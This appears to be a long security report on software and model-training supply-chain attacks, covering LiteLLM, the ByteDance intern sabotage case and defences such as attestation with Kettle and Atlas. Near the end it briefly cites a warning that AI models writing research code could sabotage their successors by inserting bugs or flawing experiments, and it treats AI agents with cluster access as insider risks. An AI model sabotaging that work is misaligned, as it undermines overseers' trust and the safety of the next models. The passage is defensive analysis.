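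LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23. Users had reason to be careful about the new key, because a thief with an owner's token could also have published one. A week later, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint to its incident report and noted that GitHub now showed the commit containing it as verified.

Since version 1.111.0-dev.3, announced on November 15, the project has used keyless signing, so there is no stored key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) quotes the instructions in a December 4 release for checking that the signature belongs to the release workflow on the main branch of the release repository. This check is more informative than the old one, but it would not have exposed version 1.107.0. The attacker had changed the genuine repository and used its genuine workflow, so users would have seen the identity they expected.

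LiteLLM has also committed to a permanent private registry to replace the temporary one. Customers will get fixes for the most severe flaws there before the public does, because attackers can now use an AI model to compare two versions of a program and find the flaw that the new version repairs. The October attack did not affect customers of the temporary registry, but the company found that it could not sustain publishing everything twice. In the same weeks, it had relaxed its approval rule to keep up with the extra releases. The permanent registry will need enough staff or automation that engineers can keep up while using their office laptops.

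## Protecting the training run: sabotage at ByteDance and hardware attestation

An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, admits that he interfered with a colleague's training jobs in 2024. Unlike LiteLLM's attacker, who broke in to reach the project's users, he already had a login to the machines, and the damage stayed inside the company. He, the company and his former colleagues disagree about how much he did and why.

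### What ByteDance confirmed

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media described a trainee who had planted code in a GPU cluster and caused up to $10 million in damage, according to Fortune (2024). Some posts said 8,000 GPUs were affected.

ByteDance responded on October 19. In the translation that Futurism quotes, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It had dismissed him in August. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large models. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports the company called the rumoured losses exaggerated but gave no figure. Another rumour, that the intern had used malware from Hugging Face, remains unconfirmed.

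In November ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) calls it unusual to sue an intern, and to seek so much money. The company alleged that Tian tampered with code in June and July because he disliked how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024).

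The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about $75,000. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, he also forfeited his intern wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of those wages and some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

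### Three versions of the sabotage

Tian said on a podcast on October 12, 2026, that a new intern had been shutting down other people's programs and the team's leader did nothing, so he retaliated with a program he had asked GPT to write. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did this by hand about five times in ten days.

Former colleagues then circulated a document of more than 10,000 characters, and three people put their names to it.

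| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About ten days | About four months, until July 30 |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or freezing programs | Altering shared weights and PyTorch's own files |
| What suffered | One research project | One intern's experiments | An image project, then a much larger video project |

The colleagues were among the people harmed, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) stresses that their claims are one-sided and need checking against the original evidence. But only their account has enough technical detail to test defences against, so it serves below as a scenario that may not be accurate.

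In that version, training on the image project kept failing from March. It recovered when the project's author downloaded a fresh copy of a language model's weights, and the team later found that somebody had altered the copy in a shared folder. The trouble then spread to the video project, where the loss, a measure of the model's errors during training, would suddenly jump or the job would quit without explanation. The same code would work once and fail the next time. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause.

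On July 30 a team member happened to notice strange changes to PyTorch's data-loading code inside a container on one machine. The machine's login records listed only its owner and Tian. The next day the team found what looked like sabotage code in Tian's personal folder. The document alleges that these scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files, then restored the files' original dates and permissions so the failures would look random.

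### Another insider in Beijing

Few cases like this are public. Companies have little reason to publicize them, and ByteDance commented on its own case only after rumours had spread, two months after it dismissed Tian. In the summer of 2026, China's top prosecutors publicized what they described as Beijing's first criminal case of damaging AI models.

*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (星岛头条, 2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang who worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In July and August 2024, the company told his department three times to move its files to a new cluster because the department would lose access to the old one. On September 3, Wang logged in to the old cluster with his old password, used administrator rights to delete a folder belonging to the AI games department, and went home.

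The command ran for 17 hours and destroyed 89 terabytes of training data and models before a system administrator stopped it. Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

Wang doesn't seem to have been trying to sabotage anyone's research, but the result was worse than most deliberate sabotage.

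### Defences against someone with a login

Most of the attacks on released software began with an outsider who had to steal something, whereas an insider on a training cluster already has a valid account. The example team shares its cluster with the rest of the company. Four controls are relevant.

**Review of training code and configuration.** In the colleagues' version, the damage was in the installed copy of PyTorch and a shared file of weights, both outside the repository. Review helps with these only if the job runs exactly what the reviewers approved. The example team could start every training job from a container image named by its digest and stop people from logging in to the container while the job runs. A program could also compare the digests of the installed files with those in the image, which would expose a change even if someone had restored the file's date.

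Each job should run under its own identity that can write only to that job's folders, and shared folders should be read-only. On a well-configured cluster, ordinary users can't stop one another's programs, so Tian presumably had administrator rights on the machines or shared an account with his target. Access also has to end on time. Wang's old password still worked four weeks after the last notice to move, and his account could delete another department's files.

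If the image project had recorded a digest of the language model's weights when it first downloaded them, comparing the weights with that digest would have exposed the altered copy the first time a job tried to load it. The team's own checkpoints are harder to protect because no public copy exists for comparison. The training job has to record each checkpoint's digest as it saves the file, store the digest where other users can't write, and check the file against it before resuming.

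**Logs that users can't edit.** The login records pointed to Tian, but an administrator of a machine can usually edit the logs stored on it. The machine should therefore send each entry to a separate server immediately. A person or program also has to watch the logs. If Wang's command deleted files at a steady rate, it destroyed about 5 terabytes an hour, so an alarm within the first hour would have saved more than 80 terabytes.

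These controls don't solve the problem that took ByteDance's engineers the most time, which was distinguishing sabotage from ordinary failures. Large training jobs fail for many reasons other than sabotage, including faulty chips and badly chosen settings. Deterministic training of the kind Gensyn demonstrated would help. A team could rerun one step on two machines, and any difference in the result would mean one machine was faulty or someone had tampered with it.

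The controls also depend on the people who run the cluster, who can change permissions, swap images and reconfigure the log server. Hardware attestation can reduce the need to trust them.

### How hardware attestation works

Some AMD and Intel server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the processor. An administrator of the physical computer can start and stop the virtual machine but can't use software to read its memory or change it unnoticed. Engineers call this a confidential virtual machine, which is a type of trusted execution environment.

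Attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is running inside.

1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip computes a digest of each component that loads, such as the firmware, the operating system's kernel, its start-up settings and the disk image.
2. The security processor combines these digests into a single value, called the measurement.
3. A program inside the virtual machine asks for a report. It can include 64 bytes of its own choosing, for example the digest of a file.
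4. The security processor signs the report with a key that no software can reach. A chain of certificates connects the key to AMD or Intel.
5. The person checking the report verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the value they expect.

The second step uses the digest function H repeatedly. If the machine loads firmware F, then kernel K, then disk image D, the measurement grows like this, where ‖ means joining two values end to end:

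- M₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F))
- M₂ = H(M₁ ‖ H(K))
- M₃ = H(M₂ ‖ H(D))

If an administrator swaps the kernel, M₂ changes, and so does M₃. To hide the swap, they would need a disk image that restores M₃ to its expected value. That means finding an input that hashes to a particular digest, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if a program inside later downloads a malicious package.

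### Kettle: a new protected machine for each build

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source build system from the company Confidential.ai that combines this mechanism with SLSA provenance. The system is designed for ordinary software, but its makers define a build broadly as any process that turns inputs into outputs. It might suit the example team's convert step, because that step is short and may not need a GPU.

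A build runs as follows.

1. The developer pins every dependency to a digest in a lockfile and submits a commit together with a random number.
2. The host computer starts a fresh confidential virtual machine from Kettle's own disk image.
3. Kettle fetches the code and dependencies and stops if a digest doesn't match.
4. It runs the project's normal build commands and computes a digest of each output.
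5. It writes a SLSA provenance record and places that record's digest, along with the random number, in the attestation report.
6. The processor signs the report.

The signature on the report therefore also protects the provenance, and there is no signing key inside the virtual machine for a malicious build step to steal. Without repeating the build, a user can check the report's signature and compare a few digests to confirm that the report matches the provenance and the provenance matches the downloaded file.

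The user also needs to know which measurement to expect. Kettle's disk image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from the public source and calculate the measurement. A customer with secret source code can also check the virtual machine's report before sending the machine any code.

Arko and Asad assume that an attacker may control the host's operating system, the cloud company's administrative tools, the network and the storage for finished files. They trust AMD and Intel. They also trust code repositories and package registries to identify versions correctly, but don't assume the code is safe. They exclude physical attacks on the chip and don't claim to stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. The host can also refuse to run the build. The paper gives no measurements of how much Kettle slows builds.

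Kettle's claim to meet the isolation rules of SLSA Build Level 3 is somewhat doubtful, because Kettle writes the provenance inside the same virtual machine that runs the project's build commands. The paper proposes an inner sandbox to protect Kettle from those commands, but leaves it to future work. Without it, a malicious build step that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with Kettle or request a report for a false record. The measurement would still look normal because the machine had started normally. An earlier design by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, which the paper discusses, already puts the build commands in a sandbox.

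### Atlas: a signed history of the model

Kettle's record describes one build, but the example model goes through several steps, and a change at any of them could spoil the result. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a framework from Intel Labs that links the steps together.

Atlas attaches a small monitoring program to each stage of the pipeline and runs the stage in a trusted execution environment. The program computes digests of the stage's inputs and outputs. When the stage finishes, the program signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software, which also includes the digest of each input's record. For the example team, the record for the converted weights would contain the digest of the training record, which would contain the digests of the records for the conversations and the base weights. If someone later edited the training record, its digest would no longer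 match the one in the record for the converted weights.

The records go into a public-style log, an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor, which also holds the expected digests. Before a stage uses an input, Atlas checks it in three ways:

- The right party signed the record, and the file's digest matches the expected one.
- The recorded software and operations are the ones the policy calls for.
- The earlier history is acceptable, as far back as the policy asks.

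The framework treats the cloud provider, model hubs and even the model's own producer as possible attackers who may collude. It trusts the log's operators and the verifiers. This threat model is broader than Kettle's, but there is less evidence for the framework's security. The security analysis is an argument about how each mechanism would respond to each threat, with no simulated attacks. The prototype also runs the verification software inside the monitoring program, although the design calls for a separate service.

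Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of writing the records. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They describe these measurements as preliminary. They also cite work on protected fine-tuning of Llama 2, a larger language model, that found an overhead below 10%.

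An 8% overhead would add just under four hours and about $115 to the example team's two-day job. That is modest, but the team's actual overhead may differ. The prototype's attestation covers the main processor but not the GPU, where nearly all of the team's training happens. The prototype also doesn't yet coordinate several protected machines working on one model. Older job schedulers often can't supply the detailed monitoring that Atlas needs, which could be a problem on the team's Slurm cluster.

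| | Kettle | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | One build | Each stage, linked to earlier ones |
| Possible attackers | Host, cloud operators, network, file storage | Computer providers, hubs, model producers |
| Trusted parties | Chip makers; repositories for identity only | Chip makers, log operators, people who verify |
| Measured slowdown | None reported | Under 8% in small fine-tuning tests |
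| Main technical gap | No sandbox between Kettle and the build | No attestation for GPUs or multi-machine training |

### Sabotage that still gets a valid record

Attestation would have helped against some of what the colleagues alleged at ByteDance. With Atlas, a job would have rejected the altered language model if the log already held the correct digest. A fresh virtual machine for each job would have discarded any PyTorch files replaced on the previous one. This protection would disappear if the engineers could still log in to the virtual machine during training, because the measurement doesn't cover changes made after the machine starts.

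Neither system would have covered the one thing Tian admits to, stopping or freezing another person's programs, because attestation does not keep a job running. Ordinary permissions are the right defence against that.

Poisoned data is another gap. If an employee planted a backdoor in the support conversations before they were approved, Atlas would accurately record the training of a backdoored model. Neither system would stop a malicious package that a lockfile names correctly, or a harmful script that reviewers approved. Arko and Asad acknowledge that attestation proves "identity, not intent".

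Reviewers therefore matter even on perfectly protected hardware, and they may increasingly have to review work by AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes on its Alignment Science Blog that it uses existing models to write research code and produce training data for their successors. It warns that a model could sabotage this work, for example by inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments, which could make the next generation less safe.

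An AI agent with cluster access is much like an intern with a login, so the same controls apply. The agent needs its own account. If it uses an engineer's access, as LiteLLM's experimental agent tool used an owner's token, its logins will be recorded under the engineer's name, and it will be able to do everything the engineer can.

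## Which control would have stopped which attack

The thirteen cases below run from PyTorch in 2023 to LiteLLM in October 2026. They differ mainly in what the attacker started with, such as a pull request, a stolen token or a valid login, so a defence that would have stopped one attack immediately may do nothing against another.

Each cell supposes that the project had that one control fully in force before the attack began, and that everything else stayed the same. The labels mean:

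- Blocked: the attack would have failed.
- Limited: the attacker would have needed more time or done less damage.
- Revealed: anyone who checked would have noticed. An installer or cluster that refuses whatever fails the check would turn this into a block for its own users.
- Bypassed: the control was in force and the attack succeeded anyway.

A question mark means that there is a good case for a different label.

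| Attack | Review | Provenance | Ephemeral runners, minimal credentials | Signing | Isolation | Drift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2023 | Blocked? | Revealed | Blocked | Revealed | Blocked | Revealed |
| Ultralytics, first wave, 2024 | Limited | Bypassed? | Limited | Bypassed | Blocked | Revealed |
| Ultralytics, second wave, 2024 | No effect | Revealed | Blocked | Revealed | Blocked? | Revealed |
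| ByteDance, colleagues' version, 2024 | No effect | Revealed | Limited | Revealed | Blocked? | Revealed |
| Beijing file deletion, 2024 | No effect | No effect | Blocked | No effect | Blocked | Limited |
| Trivy's moved tags, March 2026 | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | Blocked | Revealed? |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No effect | Revealed | Blocked | Revealed | Blocked? | Revealed |
| OpenAI's signing workflow, March 2026 | No effect | Revealed | Limited | Revealed | Limited | No effect |
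| TanStack, May 2026 | No effect | Bypassed? | Limited | Bypassed | Blocked | Revealed |
| Mistral's Python client, May 2026 | No effect | Revealed | Blocked? | Revealed | No effect | Revealed |
| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | Blocked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | No effect | Revealed |
| Injected workflows, October 2026 | Blocked? | No effect | Blocked | No effect | No effect | Revealed |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Bypassed | Revealed | Bypassed? | Bypassed | Bypassed | Revealed? |

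The researchers who broke into PyTorch published nothing malicious, so the PyTorch row covers what they could have done next. In the OpenAI row, signing and provenance refer to the Axios library, whose maintainers would have had to supply the signatures and provenance records.

Isolation would have blocked eight of the thirteen attacks, or five if every judgment marked with a question mark in its column is wrong. Minimal credentials would have blocked six and limited five. Both work without effort from users, whereas signing and provenance help only users who check them.

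### The disputed cells

PyTorch required a review before merging a change, but it ran an outsider's workflow file before anyone had read it. If every outside test run had needed approval, a maintainer would have had a chance to stop the attack. The maintainer would still have had to notice what the file did, and might have been less suspicious because PyTorch had just accepted a typo fix from the same person.

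At Ultralytics, review would only have delayed the attack, because Glenn Jocher, the chief executive, started the next release himself and it contained the same miner.

Provenance counts as bypassed at Ultralytics and TanStack because users received malware with a valid provenance record, although Woodruff would dispute the word "bypassed". The table lists SLSA Level 3's separate caches under isolation because a signed record doesn't separate caches by itself.

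Minimal credentials would have limited the TanStack attack but not stopped it. If the publishing job had been the only one able to request an identity token, the May 11 uploads would have failed, but malware that didn't break the tests could still have reached npm inside the packages.

Whether isolation would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM depends on how the upload token leaked, and the accounts conflict. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes a malicious Trivy action that took the token from a GitHub Actions runner. BoostSecurity Labs found no such action in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows, and credits a researcher at Wiz with tracing the link to Trivy through LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a different service. In an early statement, LiteLLM said it suspected that a maintainer's PyPI account had been compromised. If the attackers logged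 in as a maintainer, isolation would not have helped. Mistral's row has the same problem, because nobody has explained how the attackers were able to upload.

The minimal-credentials cell is marked "bypassed" because LiteLLM's release pipeline held no permanent upload token in October. The attacker stole the owner's token, which was in an experimental tool outside the pipeline. If the control must cover every tool that can write to a repository, then it was missing, and having it would have blocked the attack.

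The same row lists drift detection as doubtful. LiteLLM had added Allstar, an OpenSSF tool that compares GitHub settings with a policy, after the March attack, and the malicious release still went out. An attacker with an owner's token may also be able to switch such a tool off. A check run elsewhere that compared the published package with the source code would have been harder to disable.

For the other question marks, the outcome depends on what the control covers. Pinning would have blocked the moved Trivy tags, while an hourly check would only have detected them. Review stops injected workflows only if the rule covers every branch. Isolation added between the two Ultralytics waves would not have stopped the second, because the attacker already had the old token. At ByteDance, isolation would have failed if the intern had administrator rights, as the colleagues allege.

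### Credentials that outlived their theft

At Ultralytics, the old PyPI token still worked three days after the attacker first got in. At Trivy, the attackers moved the tags 18 days after the maintainers had disclosed the theft and begun replacing credentials. LiteLLM's master key worked for 136 days after the team had marked it for revocation. In all three cases the project already knew about a break-in or a leak.

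A team can test a revocation by trying the old credential and confirming that the service refuses it. This takes a minute for each of the example team's five credentials, but far longer for a team that has never listed its credentials. According to Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM's attacker also reached several other internal systems and mainly searched them for tokens to AI providers' services.

Four projects let an outsider's code touch something that a trusted job also used: a machine at PyTorch, a cache at Ultralytics and TanStack, and a bot's token at Trivy. TanStack had separated its jobs but overlooked the cache. A checklist therefore needs to name each shared resource, because a general rule to "isolate untrusted code" is easy to satisfy on paper while something is still shared.

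### Genuine signatures and outside discovery

In four of the thirteen cases, the project's own pipeline signed the malicious release, as SolarWinds' did in 2020. In each case the attacker controlled something that came before signing. There were useful clues elsewhere, such as a misspelled repository name at LiteLLM and a failed run at TanStack.

Outsiders raised most of the alarms. The times below run from the first malicious upload, or from the first moved tag at Trivy.

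| Attack | First alarm | Who raised it | Removed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first wave | 2 h 55 min | Google Colab, by blocking a user | 12 h 24 min |
| Ultralytics, second wave | 2 h 19 min | Adnan Khan, a security researcher | 8 h 27 min |
| Trivy's moved tags | Within 2 h 55 min | Unclear | About 12 h |
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 9 min | A researcher at FutureSearch | About 40 min |
| TanStack | 6 min | A scanner from the security firm Socket | Unclear; npm's staff had to do it |
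| LiteLLM, October | About 1 h 20 min | LiteLLM, by its own account | 1 h 44 min on PyPI |

The reported times for LiteLLM in March conflict. The company says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, more than an hour after the first upload. Either one of the times is wrong or somebody else had already warned PyPI.

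The discovery was partly luck, because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until it crashed the machine. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) names Callum McMahon of FutureSearch as the first to raise the alarm. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the GitHub discussion with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it, Integrity360 reports.

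Quiet attacks can last for months, while obvious ones are discovered within hours. According to reports collected by Hamer and colleagues, the SolarWinds intruders got in by September 2019 and first inserted empty code to see whether developers would notice. They began adding the backdoor in February 2020, and the security firm FireEye found it that December. ByteDance says its intern's tampering spanned June and July 2024. Even the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October held the owner's token for 11 days before publishing anything.

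### What research across many companies adds

*Closing the Chain* ranks security tasks by how much of an attacker's behaviour they counter. Besides SolarWinds, it covers Log4j and XZ Utils. Log4j is a logging library with an accidental flaw that criminals exploited. XZ Utils is a compression library whose attacker spent years becoming a trusted maintainer. Hamer and colleagues worked in four steps.

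1. Two researchers read the 106 reports and labelled each thing the attackers did with a technique from ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the nonprofit MITRE. They found 114 different techniques.
2. The team matched techniques to tasks in four ways. It followed existing cross-references between security standards, asked a language model about each pair, used MITRE's own list of countermeasures, and collected the advice in the reports.
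3. It kept a match only if at least three of the four methods agreed, which left 235 of 4,366.
4. It scored each task by multiplying the number of attacks it would have countered by the number of techniques.

Role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions their job needs, counters 30 techniques across all three attacks and scores 3 × 30 = 90. Multi-factor authentication counters two techniques across two attacks and scores 2 × 2 = 4.

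The adoption figures come from *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025). Williams interviewed 61 people at nine companies in the United States and Europe that were already working on software supply chain security. Each company received a score from 0 (not started) to 1 (done everywhere) for each task.

| Task | Score in *Closing the Chain* | Average adoption at nine companies |
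|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 90 | 0.81 |
| System monitoring | 87 | 0.81 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 75 | 0.91 |
| Monitoring changes to settings | 33 | 0.81 |
| Scanning tools for each environment | 27 | Not assessed |
| Protecting branches | Outside the top ten | 0.53 |
| Ephemeral credentials | Outside the top ten | 0.22 |
| Monitoring builds | Outside the top ten | 0.18 |
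| Delivering provenance | Outside the top ten | 0.08 |
| Reproducible builds | Outside the top ten | 0.03 |

An average of 0.08 for delivering provenance could come from three companies with small pilots, at 0.25 each, and six with nothing, or from one company that had nearly finished and eight with nothing. It therefore doesn't mean that 8% of the companies deliver provenance. No company had fully adopted reproducible builds.

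Companies would be wrong to conclude from the two studies that they have already done what matters and can ignore provenance. Counting the techniques each control counters favours broad controls, because SolarWinds' attackers used 94 techniques, many of them inside customers' networks after the backdoor had arrived. A control that breaks the one step an attack depends on might counter a single technique and score only 3. In addition, Log4j wasn't a pipeline attack.

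SLSA also ranks lower because it is narrow. It contributes only six of the 73 tasks and 7% to 9% of the useful ones, depending on the attack. Hamer and colleagues attribute this to the requirements that SLSA dropped in version 1.0.

The adoption figures come from interviews in 2022 and 2023, when trusted publishing had barely begun, so ephemeral credentials have probably spread since. But these companies cared about security more than most, so a typical company would probably have scored lower at the time. Because of confidentiality agreements, one researcher did all the interviewing and scoring, although the companies reviewed their scores.

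Some of the reasons for low adoption came up at a meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 companies, summarized in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025). Some participants thought reproducible builds were achievable with enough work, while others saw little value in getting the same output twice and preferred provenance. One company had built its process around an early SLSA draft and had to change it when version 1.0 came out. Another was trying to document a pipeline that had been running for more than 30 years.

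Participants also wanted to keep records of past builds so that a program could flag unusual ones, though they expected an experienced developer would still have to judge each alarm. One said "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots", since common analysis tools don't work on them. The XZ attacker had hidden the trigger for the backdoor in a build script.

### Costs and order of adoption

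Several participants recommended that each team pick one to three improvements a quarter. At that pace, the six defences would take six to 18 months. One participant added that completion rose from 40% to 90% once managers required someone from the business side to be present when a team chose its improvements, because teams otherwise didn't get the time to carry them out.

A small model team should start with credentials and review, which take very little effort. The example team can replace stored passwords with identity tokens wherever a service accepts them, revoke credentials it no longer uses, pin its workflow steps and set a minimum release age for packages. With four pipeline changes a month and 15 minutes per review, review takes one hour a month.

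Separate storage and accounts for each step come next, since they take a few days to set up. Signing should wait until the team can also configure its cluster to reject unsigned images. Provenance for the training job comes last. If one engineer needs two months to build the training service, that is over 3% of the five-person team's working year. GitHub can produce a provenance record for the container image much sooner.

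**A large open-source project** runs code from strangers all day, so isolation comes first. Starting every job on a clean machine may be too expensive. At the earlier estimate of $5 per clean start of a GPU server, 200 tests a day would cost $1,000, while ten release builds would cost $50. This difference in cost leads to PyTorch's compromise of using fresh machines for releases and reusing machines for some tests.

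Trusted publishing and attestations take little extra work with the standard publishing tools. Review is harder to keep up because volunteers are busy, and projects with a single maintainer need staged publishing instead. A project with several maintainers should name enough approvers to handle its busiest week. LiteLLM relaxed its review rule during its own busiest week.

A frontier laboratory has money and security staff, but it also has thousands of employees with logins and many more machines to configure. OpenAI's new package settings, for example, hadn't yet reached the two devices that the TanStack malware infected. A laboratory like this should start with separate identities for each job, logs that administrators can't edit, and permissions that expire on schedule, because these also protect unreleased models from insiders. AI agents need the same limits. A participant at the meeting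 that Lin and colleagues describe complained that employees need a badge to enter, while a language model can reach everything inside.

Provenance is more useful to a laboratory than to the example team, because one training service can cover hundreds of jobs. Google's gradual rollout of its internal release checks is the best precedent for adopting it. Hardware attestation can wait, because the prototype doesn't yet cover GPUs and the expense could be large. It would add up to $8 million to a $100 million training run if the 8% upper bound from the small Atlas tests held at that scale.

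### How far to trust the comparison

The table doesn't account for attackers who would have worked around a new obstacle, as LiteLLM's October attacker did by turning off the review rule. In some cells marked "blocked", the control would in practice only have delayed the attack, and perhaps made a second attempt easier to detect.

Attacks that a control stops rarely lead to public reports, so controls look less effective than they are. Suppose attackers target 100 projects, half of which use a control that stops 80% of attacks. The attackers succeed at all 50 projects without the control and at 10 of the 50 with it. The public then reads about 60 successful attacks, including 10 that got past the control, but not about the 40 it stopped.

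The cases are also few and related. Researchers link the group TeamPCP to the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM (in March), TanStack and Mistral, so four rows of the table may reflect one group's habits. Williams and Migues cite the security firm Sonatype's count of 512,847 malicious open-source packages in a single year. Most are probably not hijacked releases of genuine projects, but the public cases are still a small selection that favours popular software and mistakes that were easy to notice. Many of the technical accounts come from firms that sell pipeline security.

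Evidence is thinnest for attacks on training itself. Only the two Chinese cases concern training clusters, and the account of one is disputed. None of the thirteen cases involves an outsider who altered a model's weights or poisoned its training data. Such attacks may be rare, or they may have gone unnoticed.
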